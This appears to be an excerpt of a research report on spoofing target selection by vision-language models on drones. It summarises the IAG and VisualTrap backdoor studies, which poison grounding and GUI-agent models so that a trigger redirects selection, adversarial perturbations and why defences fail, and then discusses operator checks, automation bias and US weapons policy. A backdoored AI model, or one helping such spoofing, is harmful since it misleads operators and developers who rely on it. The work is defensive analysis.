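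|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 10.8% | 0.076 | 9.3% |
| Memory weighting | 0.476 | 9.5% | 0.101 | 10.6% |
| Robust-SAM | 0.515 | 9.0% | 0.129 | 3.5% |
| Both | 0.532 | 8.5% | 0.133 | 4.5% |

The two defences together recovered about a quarter of the lost overlap when every frame was altered. When only the first frame was altered, they recovered less than a tenth, although Robust-SAM reduced the share of off-target boxes from 9.3% to 3.5%. LRR's results look much better, but its tests were weaker and used a different tracker. They also don't show how LRR would perform against an attacker who had planned for it.

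### Backdoors that let the attacker choose the object

An adversary who trains a backdoor into a model doesn't have to find a weakness in the finished version. The model works normally until a trigger appears.

*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes an open model, trains it further with some poisoned examples and uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. A developer then downloads it and builds it into a product. Earlier backdoors usually linked one fixed trigger to one fixed output, which is of limited use for grounding because each picture contains different objects.

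IAG's trigger varies with the object the attacker wants selected. A second network takes the picture and a description of that object, and produces a faint pattern to add to the picture. Different patterns would make the backdoored model select van B or van C. If the attack works, the operator's description doesn't affect the result.

Li and colleagues tested three models. The table shows their results for InternVL-2.5-8B, with 5% of the eligible training images poisoned.

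| Images | Selects attacker's object when triggered | Correct without trigger | Correct, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 66.9% | 89.5% | 90.3% |
| RefCOCO+ | 68.1% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| RefCOCOg | 50.2% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Flickr30k Entities | 45.8% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| ShowUI (web pages) | 32.3% | 75.7% | 76.7% |

On RefCOCO, the attack succeeded 58.9% of the time with LLaVA and 48.9% with Ferret. Poisoning 1% of the images instead of 5% lowered the success rate by only about five points. Without a trigger, the backdoored InternVL was at most about two points less accurate than the clean model, so an ordinary benchmark would give a developer little reason to suspect it.

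For comparison, Li and colleagues attacked the clean InternVL with a standard perturbation, which succeeded only 5.4% of the time on RefCOCO, and they conclude that the backdoor is necessary. That conclusion may overstate the backdoor's importance, since the 2024 permuted attack by Gao and colleagues produced the wanted box 30.1% of the time on a different model, with twice the cap and twice as many rounds of calculation.

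### A poisoned part in a larger system

*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate computer and phone screens. These agents are very different from drones, but they also turn a description into a location. A planning model might generate an instruction to press the "submit" button, and a grounding model then finds the button and returns its coordinates.

VisualTrap poisons the data used to train the grounding model to find things on a screen. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of the agent that someone will later build with it. The trigger is a small patch, and the poisoned model points to it whatever the description. The attacker puts the patch where they want the agent to click, instead of describing the wanted object to a network that makes the trigger, as in IAG.

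With 10% of the training examples poisoned, Qwen2-VL-7B pointed to the patch in 94.8% of tests, compared with 2.0% for a clean model. On screens without the patch, the poisoned model's accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 79.0% for the clean model. The attack worked just as well on desktop screens, although the training data contained only web pages and phone screens.

The backdoor can remain in the grounding model when a developer builds it into an agent. Even if a separate planning model chooses the right button and describes it perfectly, the agent will still click on the patch. Ye and colleagues also report that the backdoor survived further training on clean data for specific tasks. Poisoning only the image-processing part of Qwen2-VL-7B produced a success rate of 95.9%, so a developer who replaced only the language part might keep the backdoor.

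A drone system made of several models could have the same problem. In the builders' yard, correct transcription and parsing wouldn't help if the grounding model had a backdoor. CloudTrack differs somewhat, because a backdoored verifier could accept the wrong van only if the detector had proposed it.

### Finding or removing a backdoor

Li and colleagues tested a range of defences against IAG. These are some of the results for InternVL on RefCOCO.

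| Defence | Attack success | Correct without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Smoothing the image (median filter) | 66.9% | 89.1% |
| JPEG compression | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Retraining on clean data | 63.6% | 88.8% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 66.2% | 89.5% |
| PAR, a defence for image-text models | 66.1% | 88.8% |

Only compression made much difference, and it reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success rate. Spectral Signature and Beatrix, two tools for detecting backdoors, lowered the success rate on RefCOCO+ only from 68.1% to 67.5% and 67.2%, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that many defences look for a fixed pattern, which IAG doesn't have.

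Some of these defences are called "adaptive", meaning that a user cleans the image or the model. The attacker didn't adapt to any of them, but they still failed, so an adaptive attack would hardly have been necessary.

Checking the training data may be more promising, because the poisoned examples in both studies have wrong labels. In VisualTrap, for instance, a description of a button comes with the coordinates of the patch. If a share *p* of the examples is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is

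1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the examples in a dataset are poisoned, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are poisoned, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. But a reviewer would also find innocent mistakes, which are common in grounding datasets, and would have to work out which errors followed a pattern.

This only helps a developer who has the data, and someone who downloads a finished model usually has just the weights. A digital signature can show that the file is the one the publisher released, which protects against a tampered copy. It doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in the IAG scenario, or unknowingly used poisoned data, as in VisualTrap. For a model that selects targets, a developer therefore has reason to prefer a publisher who can document where the training data came from, and to keep records of any further training.

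### What would work from the air

The success rates above all come from digital images. None of them estimates how often an attack would work on a drone in flight.

The most direct route is to alter frames after the camera captures them. In CloudTrack, an adversary who controlled the network link or the server could do this. Authentication tags on the compressed frames, like those for commands, would let the server reject frames altered in transit. They wouldn't help if the adversary had taken over the server or the drone's own software.

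An adversary with this much access could also change the returned box or substitute a picture of another yard. The advantage of a perturbation is that an operator watching the altered video still sees the right yard.

Someone on the ground has far less control. They can print a pattern and fix it to a van's roof, but they can't alter the tarmac, the truck and the other vans by a few levels each. Distance also leaves them fewer pixels to change. A van that appears 30 pixels long and 12 wide has 1,080 colour values. Closing the gap of 0.35 in the earlier example would mean changing each value by about 324 levels, but the scale has only 255. This is a rough estimate, because pixels on the van probably matter more than average. A printed pattern doesn't have to be faint, but a person would notice a bold one more easily.

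The pattern would also have to work from many angles. If the drone looks at a flat roof from 60 degrees off vertical, the pattern appears about half as long from front to back as it does from directly above. Printing changes the colours, and sunlight, shadow and motion blur change them again. The white-box attacks on SAM2, by contrast, worked on exact pixels.

An attacker could also interfere with the camera. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated sound that shakes the sensor and electromagnetic signals that disturb its electronics. TempRMOT's HOTA fell to 56.9 with the sound and 51.5 with the electromagnetic signals, compared with 49.9 when they altered the pixels directly. They assumed that the attacker had an accurate model of how the sensor responds, and they acknowledge that the simulation can't fully capture sensor noise, differences between devices or changing surroundings.

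Video compression may weaken an attack, because it discards fine detail. But in the JPEG test on IAG, most of the attacks still worked at a setting that badly reduced the model's accuracy, which suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on compression for protection. In that test, the trigger was in the picture before compression. An adversary who alters the frames on the server, after the video link, avoids the link's compression.

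With a backdoor, the adversary does the hard work during training, far from the drone, but the trigger still has to reach the model. IAG's trigger covers the whole picture and depends on its contents, so the attacker would need to obtain the frame and then alter it digitally. Li and colleagues include examples with phone photos, but their method adds the trigger after the photo is taken, so those examples don't show that a trigger would survive being photographed. A patch like VisualTrap's is easier to imagine on a roof, but a drone's camera would record it at a different size, angle and brightness in every frame, whereas a patch on a screen reaches the model almost pixel for pixel.

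## Checks by the operator and by independent evidence

An operator who sees a box around the wrong van can correct the selection without knowing whether a decoy, a sign or a backdoor caused the error. This means a human check can stop attacks that the system's designers never thought of, but only if the operator can see a difference between a wrong selection and a right one.

### How people agree on what a description refers to

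People describing things to each other rarely rely on a single phrase. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) criticised what they called the literary model of reference, in which a speaker gives a description much as a writer would and the listener does not help shape it. An operator typing a description for a drone fits this model closely.

They argued that a reference in conversation has two steps. The speaker presents a description, and the listener accepts it, either openly, with a "yes" or a nod, or by letting the conversation move on. If the listener doesn't accept it, the two repair, expand or replace the description until both believe the listener has understood. A listener can have several reasons for not accepting a description, and each has a counterpart in the yard.

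| Problem | Listener's reply | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Some words didn't get through | "The dog that just what?" | Speech software lost part of the phrase |
| The description doesn't fit | "That's a toy not a dog" | No van in view has a ladder |
| The description fits several things | "Which one?" | Van D has parked by the truck |

When a listener moves on in a conversation, that is weak evidence that they understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that the listener may have misunderstood without realising it, or may be pretending to understand. Similarly, when a drone sets off after a van, the operator has only weak evidence that it is following the van they meant.

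To study the process, they seated two students with a screen between them and gave each the same 12 cards, which showed abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other had to talk with the director to put a shuffled set in the same order. The figures were hard to describe. *Collaboration on Reference to Objects*, a later attempt to model the process, gives the example of one "that looks like an angel with a stick". Over repeated rounds, pairs settled on much shorter descriptions. An operator and a drone could also develop a shorthand, such as "the ladder van", but if the drone had picked D the first time, it would keep picking D whenever the operator used the shorthand.

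Speakers also refer to things in instalments. In one exchange that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs quote, a speaker mentions a hole on the side of a tube, waits for a "yeah", and then adds which hole. An operator could likewise ask for the blue truck, check the box that the system draws around it, and then ask for the white van next to it. If an adversary had parked a second blue truck beside van B, this check would expose it before the system used it to choose a van.

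How much checking is enough depends on the job. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) say that partners aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes", and that the speaker looks for reliable evidence of that understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call the process of reaching this belief "grounding". The word means something different in "grounding model", which is a model that returns a box whether or not anyone confirms it.

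### Read-back and correlation in close air support

Close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, formalizes this process. Under US doctrine (Joint Publication 3-09.3), a controller gives the aircrew a briefing in a fixed order. The crew then read back the items where a mistake would be most serious, including the target's location and elevation, and the controller corrects any errors.

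A further step, correlation, establishes that the crew have found the right target. Read-back cannot establish this, because it tests only whether the information arrived, and a crew can repeat every digit correctly while looking at the wrong building. During correlation, the controller may direct the crew from a large landmark to a smaller one and have them describe what they see.

An operator can check a selection by leaving a detail out of the description and then asking about it. Suppose the target, van A, has a red toolbox on its roof that the typed description didn't mention. The operator asks what else is on the roof of the selected van. If one white van in ten has a red toolbox there, a wrong van will pass this test 10% of the time. Asking about a second detail that is equally rare and unrelated to the first reduces that to 1%. An adversary who built a decoy from the description alone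 wouldn't know about the toolbox, but one who had seen van A could copy it.

The question should be open ("What is on the roof?"), because asking about "the red toolbox" presupposes that there is one, and vision-language models often accept false premises.

The comparison is limited because a controller on the ground and a crew in the air usually have separate views of the target, while a drone's operator may see nothing except the drone's own video. If an adversary replaced that video with pictures of another yard, it would mislead both the operator and the model.

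### Four ways to confirm a selection

A drone system can give its operator four kinds of confirmation:

- It repeats the command: "Following the white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck."
- It describes the object it has selected: "Selected a white van with a ladder, by the north fence."
- It shows the selected object among its rivals, with a box around every van and the selected one highlighted.
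- It asks a question that separates the candidates: "Two vans fit. Do you mean the one to the left of the truck or the one to the right?"

The table shows which kinds of spoofing each can reveal to an operator who has seen van A and would recognise it.

| | Repeated command | Description of selection | Selection among rivals | Separating question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or misheard phrase | Yes, if it uses the words the model received | Yes, if it covers the changed detail | Yes, if the selection changed | Sometimes |
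| Partial decoy, van B | No | Yes, if it covers the surroundings | Yes | Yes, if the system counts B as a candidate |
| Duplicate, van D | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, if the system notices both |
| False name on van B | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, if it concerns something other than the name |
| Perturbation or backdoor | No | Yes, if an unaffected model writes it | Yes | Unlikely |

Repeating the command back to the operator is the easiest check to provide and the least informative. It can't expose a decoy, because the words are the same whichever van the system picked. It can expose a changed phrase, but only if the system repeats the text that reached the grounding model. If the ground station displays what the operator typed, the operator will see "with a ladder" even when the model received "without a ladder".

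A description of the selected object is more useful, provided that it is based on the image. A model given the operator's phrase may repeat it, so the system can have a separate model, which hasn't been given the phrase, describe the boxed object and its surroundings. The operator or software then compares the description with the command. A false label will still get through if the second model reads it too. In Burbano and colleagues' test, CloudTrack's verifier cited the false police marking as its reason for accepting the sports car, so its explanation would have reassured the operator.

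Showing the operator the selected van alongside the other candidates covers the most cases because the operator can compare them directly. CloudTrack's cut-outs would work poorly for this display because they may leave out the truck. If the detector missed the right van, A, the operator sees boxes around only B, C and D and may choose the closest match. A van that is 30 pixels long in the video may be no clearer to a person than to a model, so the drone may have to move closer first.

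The fire-lane operator from earlier has no particular van to recognise, but can still notice that the boxed van isn't next to the truck.

### Questions that separate the candidates

A good question divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. With *n* equally likely candidates, it takes at least log₂ *n* yes-or-no questions, rounded up, to guarantee finding the right one. Four vans take two questions, and thirty take five. "Does it have a ladder?" doesn't help tell A from D, because both have one.

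The system first has to notice that it needs to ask the operator a question. Yeke and colleagues counted requests for clarification as abstentions, and their six models abstained in at most 2.6% of the ambiguous cases, so they asked "which one?" no more often than that. The test ended with the model's first response, so it didn't measure whether an answer from the user would have led the model to the right object.

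A system can avoid relying on the model's own sense of doubt. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had a language model propose several possible actions and score them. They used a set of earlier examples, with known right answers, to find a score threshold. The robot keeps every option above the threshold and asks a person to choose if more than one remains. If the acceptable error rate is ε, the threshold satisfies

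P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

For ε = 0.15, the right option stays on the list at least 85% of the time. Lowering ε makes the list longer, so the robot asks for help more often.

For a drone, the options on the list could be vans. The guarantee holds on average over new situations that resemble the earlier examples, and an adversary can create one that doesn't. If the examples contained no decoys, the list may omit the true van in far more than 15% of situations with a decoy.

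An operator who hasn't noticed van D may also give a misleading answer, such as "the one with the ladder", and assume that it identifies only one van. Asking the operator to tap one of the boxed vans avoids this problem and usually takes less time than a series of questions.

### Checks that don't rely on the description

If vans A and D both fit the operator's description, the description can't distinguish them, but other evidence may. Four common sources are coordinates, earlier sightings, another viewpoint and another type of sensor.

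Coordinates are useful if the operator has a position for van A from another source, such as a vehicle-tracking device or a mark on a map. A position that the system calculated from its own box cannot serve as a check, because it will match the box even if the box is around D.

The precision of a position depends on the viewing angle. Suppose the drone is at height *h* above flat ground and its camera points at an angle θ from straight down. If the system's measurement of that angle is off by a small amount δ, in radians, the position on the ground is off by about

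*h* × δ ÷ cos² θ

From a height of 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the calculated position by 1.7 metres when the drone looks straight down, and by 7 metres when it looks from 60 degrees off vertical. Two vans parked side by side have centres about 3 metres apart, so coordinates could tell them apart when the drone is directly overhead but not when it looks at 60 degrees. Any error in the drone's own position makes this harder, and an adversary can cause such an error by interfering with satellite navigation.

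Earlier sightings help the operator tell van A from a decoy that arrives later, if the drone has kept A in view. Any gap in the video weakens this evidence. If A drives into a shed and a similar van comes out, the record shows one continuous journey unless someone questions the gap.

A second view, from another drone or from the same drone after it has moved, can expose a trick that works from only one side. A name on one door isn't visible from the other side of the van, and a printed pattern that works on a model from the south may fail from the east. A second view doesn't expose van D, which is a real van with a real ladder.

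A different type of sensor measures something that the adversary may not have thought to copy. A thermal camera can show that D's engine is still warm and A's is cold, which would suggest that D arrived recently while A stood in the yard all night. A laser scanner measures shape, so it can distinguish a ladder from a picture of one. Neither can confirm that a van is white, so they work better alongside the ordinary camera than in place of it.

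### When two checks fail together

A second check helps much less if it misses the same wrong selections as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of wrong selections, and the system stops the drone if either one flags the selection. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong selections. If they always fail on the same cases, together they miss 20%, the same as one check alone.

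Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If both have the same miss rate *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Out of 1,000 wrong selections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

Real systems can be far from independent. Sato and colleagues combined three models from different developers, and all three missed the target together far more often than their individual error rates would suggest. Two copies of the same model would be worse, and so would two different models that received the same altered frame.

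A low combined figure can still be misleading when an adversary is involved. The 4% is an average over the wrong selections a developer included in the test, and an adversary can look for one that both checks miss and use it every time. Two camera-based models might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary pictures and still both accept van D, because D fits the description. A developer choosing a second check should ask whether one action by an adversary could defeat both. Parking a van by the truck defeats all checks that compare the picture with the phrase, but it doesn't change a position that came from a tracking device on van A.

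More checks also mean more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct selections, together they reject nearly 10%. Requiring both to object before stopping the drone would reduce false alarms to 0.25%, but would let through the 36% of wrong selections that at least one check misses, assuming the misses are independent. The better rule depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong selection.

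### Why an operator may accept a wrong selection

The operator's check can also fail. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions.

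On the monitoring task, people who had the computer did worse than those who didn't. They missed events that the computer didn't flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments, which were available and completely reliable.

A drone operator who confirms selections is in a similar position, although the participants weren't selecting targets or facing an adversary. If the system is right 99 times out of 100, pressing "yes" without looking is almost always correct until an adversary exploits the habit. The operator's errors also stop being independent of the model's. An operator who accepts whatever the verifier accepts won't catch its mistakes, even those they could have seen by looking.

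The operator's judgement is more independent if the operator gives it before seeing the system's choice. The display could number all the vans without highlighting any, and the operator would tap the intended one. Software would then compare the two choices. This takes more attention than pressing "yes", and it only suits an operator who knows the target by sight.

Another approach comes from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A drone system could occasionally highlight the wrong van on purpose and correct it as soon as the operator responds. This would keep the operator alert and give a rough measure of how often they catch errors. An operator who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The tests would also need to include difficult decoys, because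 an operator who catches a box around a blue truck might still miss one around van B.

### One operator and many drones

Confirmation takes time, which limits how many drones one operator can handle. If each drone needs a confirmation every five minutes on average, and each confirmation takes 20 seconds, fifteen drones would take up all of the operator's time.

Delays become serious well before that point, because requests don't arrive at neat intervals. If *s* is the average time for a check and *u* is the share of the operator's time that the checks take up, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a request to the operator's answer:

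*s* ÷ (1 − *u*)

| Drones | Share of operator's time | Average time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 14 | 93% | 5 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

The figures are approximate because the formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that the checks vary in length and that drones keep making requests while others are waiting. It also assumes that the operator does nothing else and never gets tired. Even so, a confirmation that works for five drones can fail for fourteen, even if the operator is just as skilled. A van moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels half a kilometre in a minute, so the picture may no longer show where it is by the time the operator answers.

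An adversary can use decoys to add to the operator's load. If decoys doubled the number of requests from ten drones in the air, checking every request would take 133% of the operator's time. The queue would then grow until the operator skipped checks or spent less time on each.

What the drone does while a request is waiting matters as much as the length of the wait. A drone that does nothing until the operator answers may lose the target during a delay, while one that goes ahead unless the operator objects has more time to do harm if the selection is wrong. US military doctrine seems to be moving towards the second arrangement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on unpublished targeting guidance approved in April 2026, quotes a passage that envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice,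 according to the guidance, a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

Sending the operator only the doubtful cases, such as those in which several models disagree, reduces the load. This works well for accidental errors, but the models may agree on the most convincing decoys, and the operator would then see only the poor ones. Adding a random sample of the confident selections would catch some of the convincing decoys and prevent the operator from assuming that every request is a problem case.

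The Pentagon's competition for software that lets one person command a mixed fleet could provide better evidence on workload. For a system that selects objects by description, testers could insert wrong selections and measure the share that operators catch as the number of drones increases. This would be more useful than measuring average confirmation time, which could fall because operators had stopped checking the selections.

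### What US policy on autonomous weapons requires

The main US policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a drone that searches for missing people or films a builders' yard, even if the military operates it.

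The directive requires designers of weapons with AI to make them resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by spoofing and decoys. If the expected countermeasures change substantially, an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again.

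These requirements are broad, and the directive attaches no error rate to them. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Developers could satisfy this wording with very different amounts of testing, and the directive does not specifically require a test with hard distractors or written labels.

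A weapon's design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition and doesn't require an operator to have constant control. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

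Some of the directive's provisions resemble the checks described above. If a weapon can't complete an engagement consistent with the operator's intentions, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The interface has to be easy for trained operators to understand and provide "transparent feedback on system status". Neither provision requires a read-back of the target or a display of the other candidate objects. A weapon that has selected the wrong object with high confidence may also not request input, because its measurements indicate that the engagement is consistent with the operator's intentions. The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

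The directive's definitions are also hard to apply when an operator selects a target by description. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A general class, such as a particular model of vehicle, doesn't count as a specific group. An operator who describes a vehicle they are watching has arguably selected an individual target. But if the operator means whatever fits the description, it works more like a general class, and the software arguably selects the target. Donnellan called these the referential and attributive uses of a description, and the same typed phrase could be used either way.

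Just Security describes a related timing problem, in which an operator approves an attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives 20 minutes later. It is unclear from the current text whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator approved the original group, but software would decide which vehicles had been part of it. CloudTrack makes a harmless version of this decision each time it loses a van and restarts from the nearest candidate.

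The directive doesn't appear to have changed in 2025, but a revision is due. President Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security's article appeared in July, and its release doesn't seem to have been publicly reported by early December. It may have been completed without an announcement, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed public version but not necessarily the one in force.

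An update might reflect the memorandum, which calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. It also orders standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, due for internal review within 120 days. Those methods could matter more to operators than a new definition of autonomy, especially if they measure how often people catch a wrong selection during an attack.
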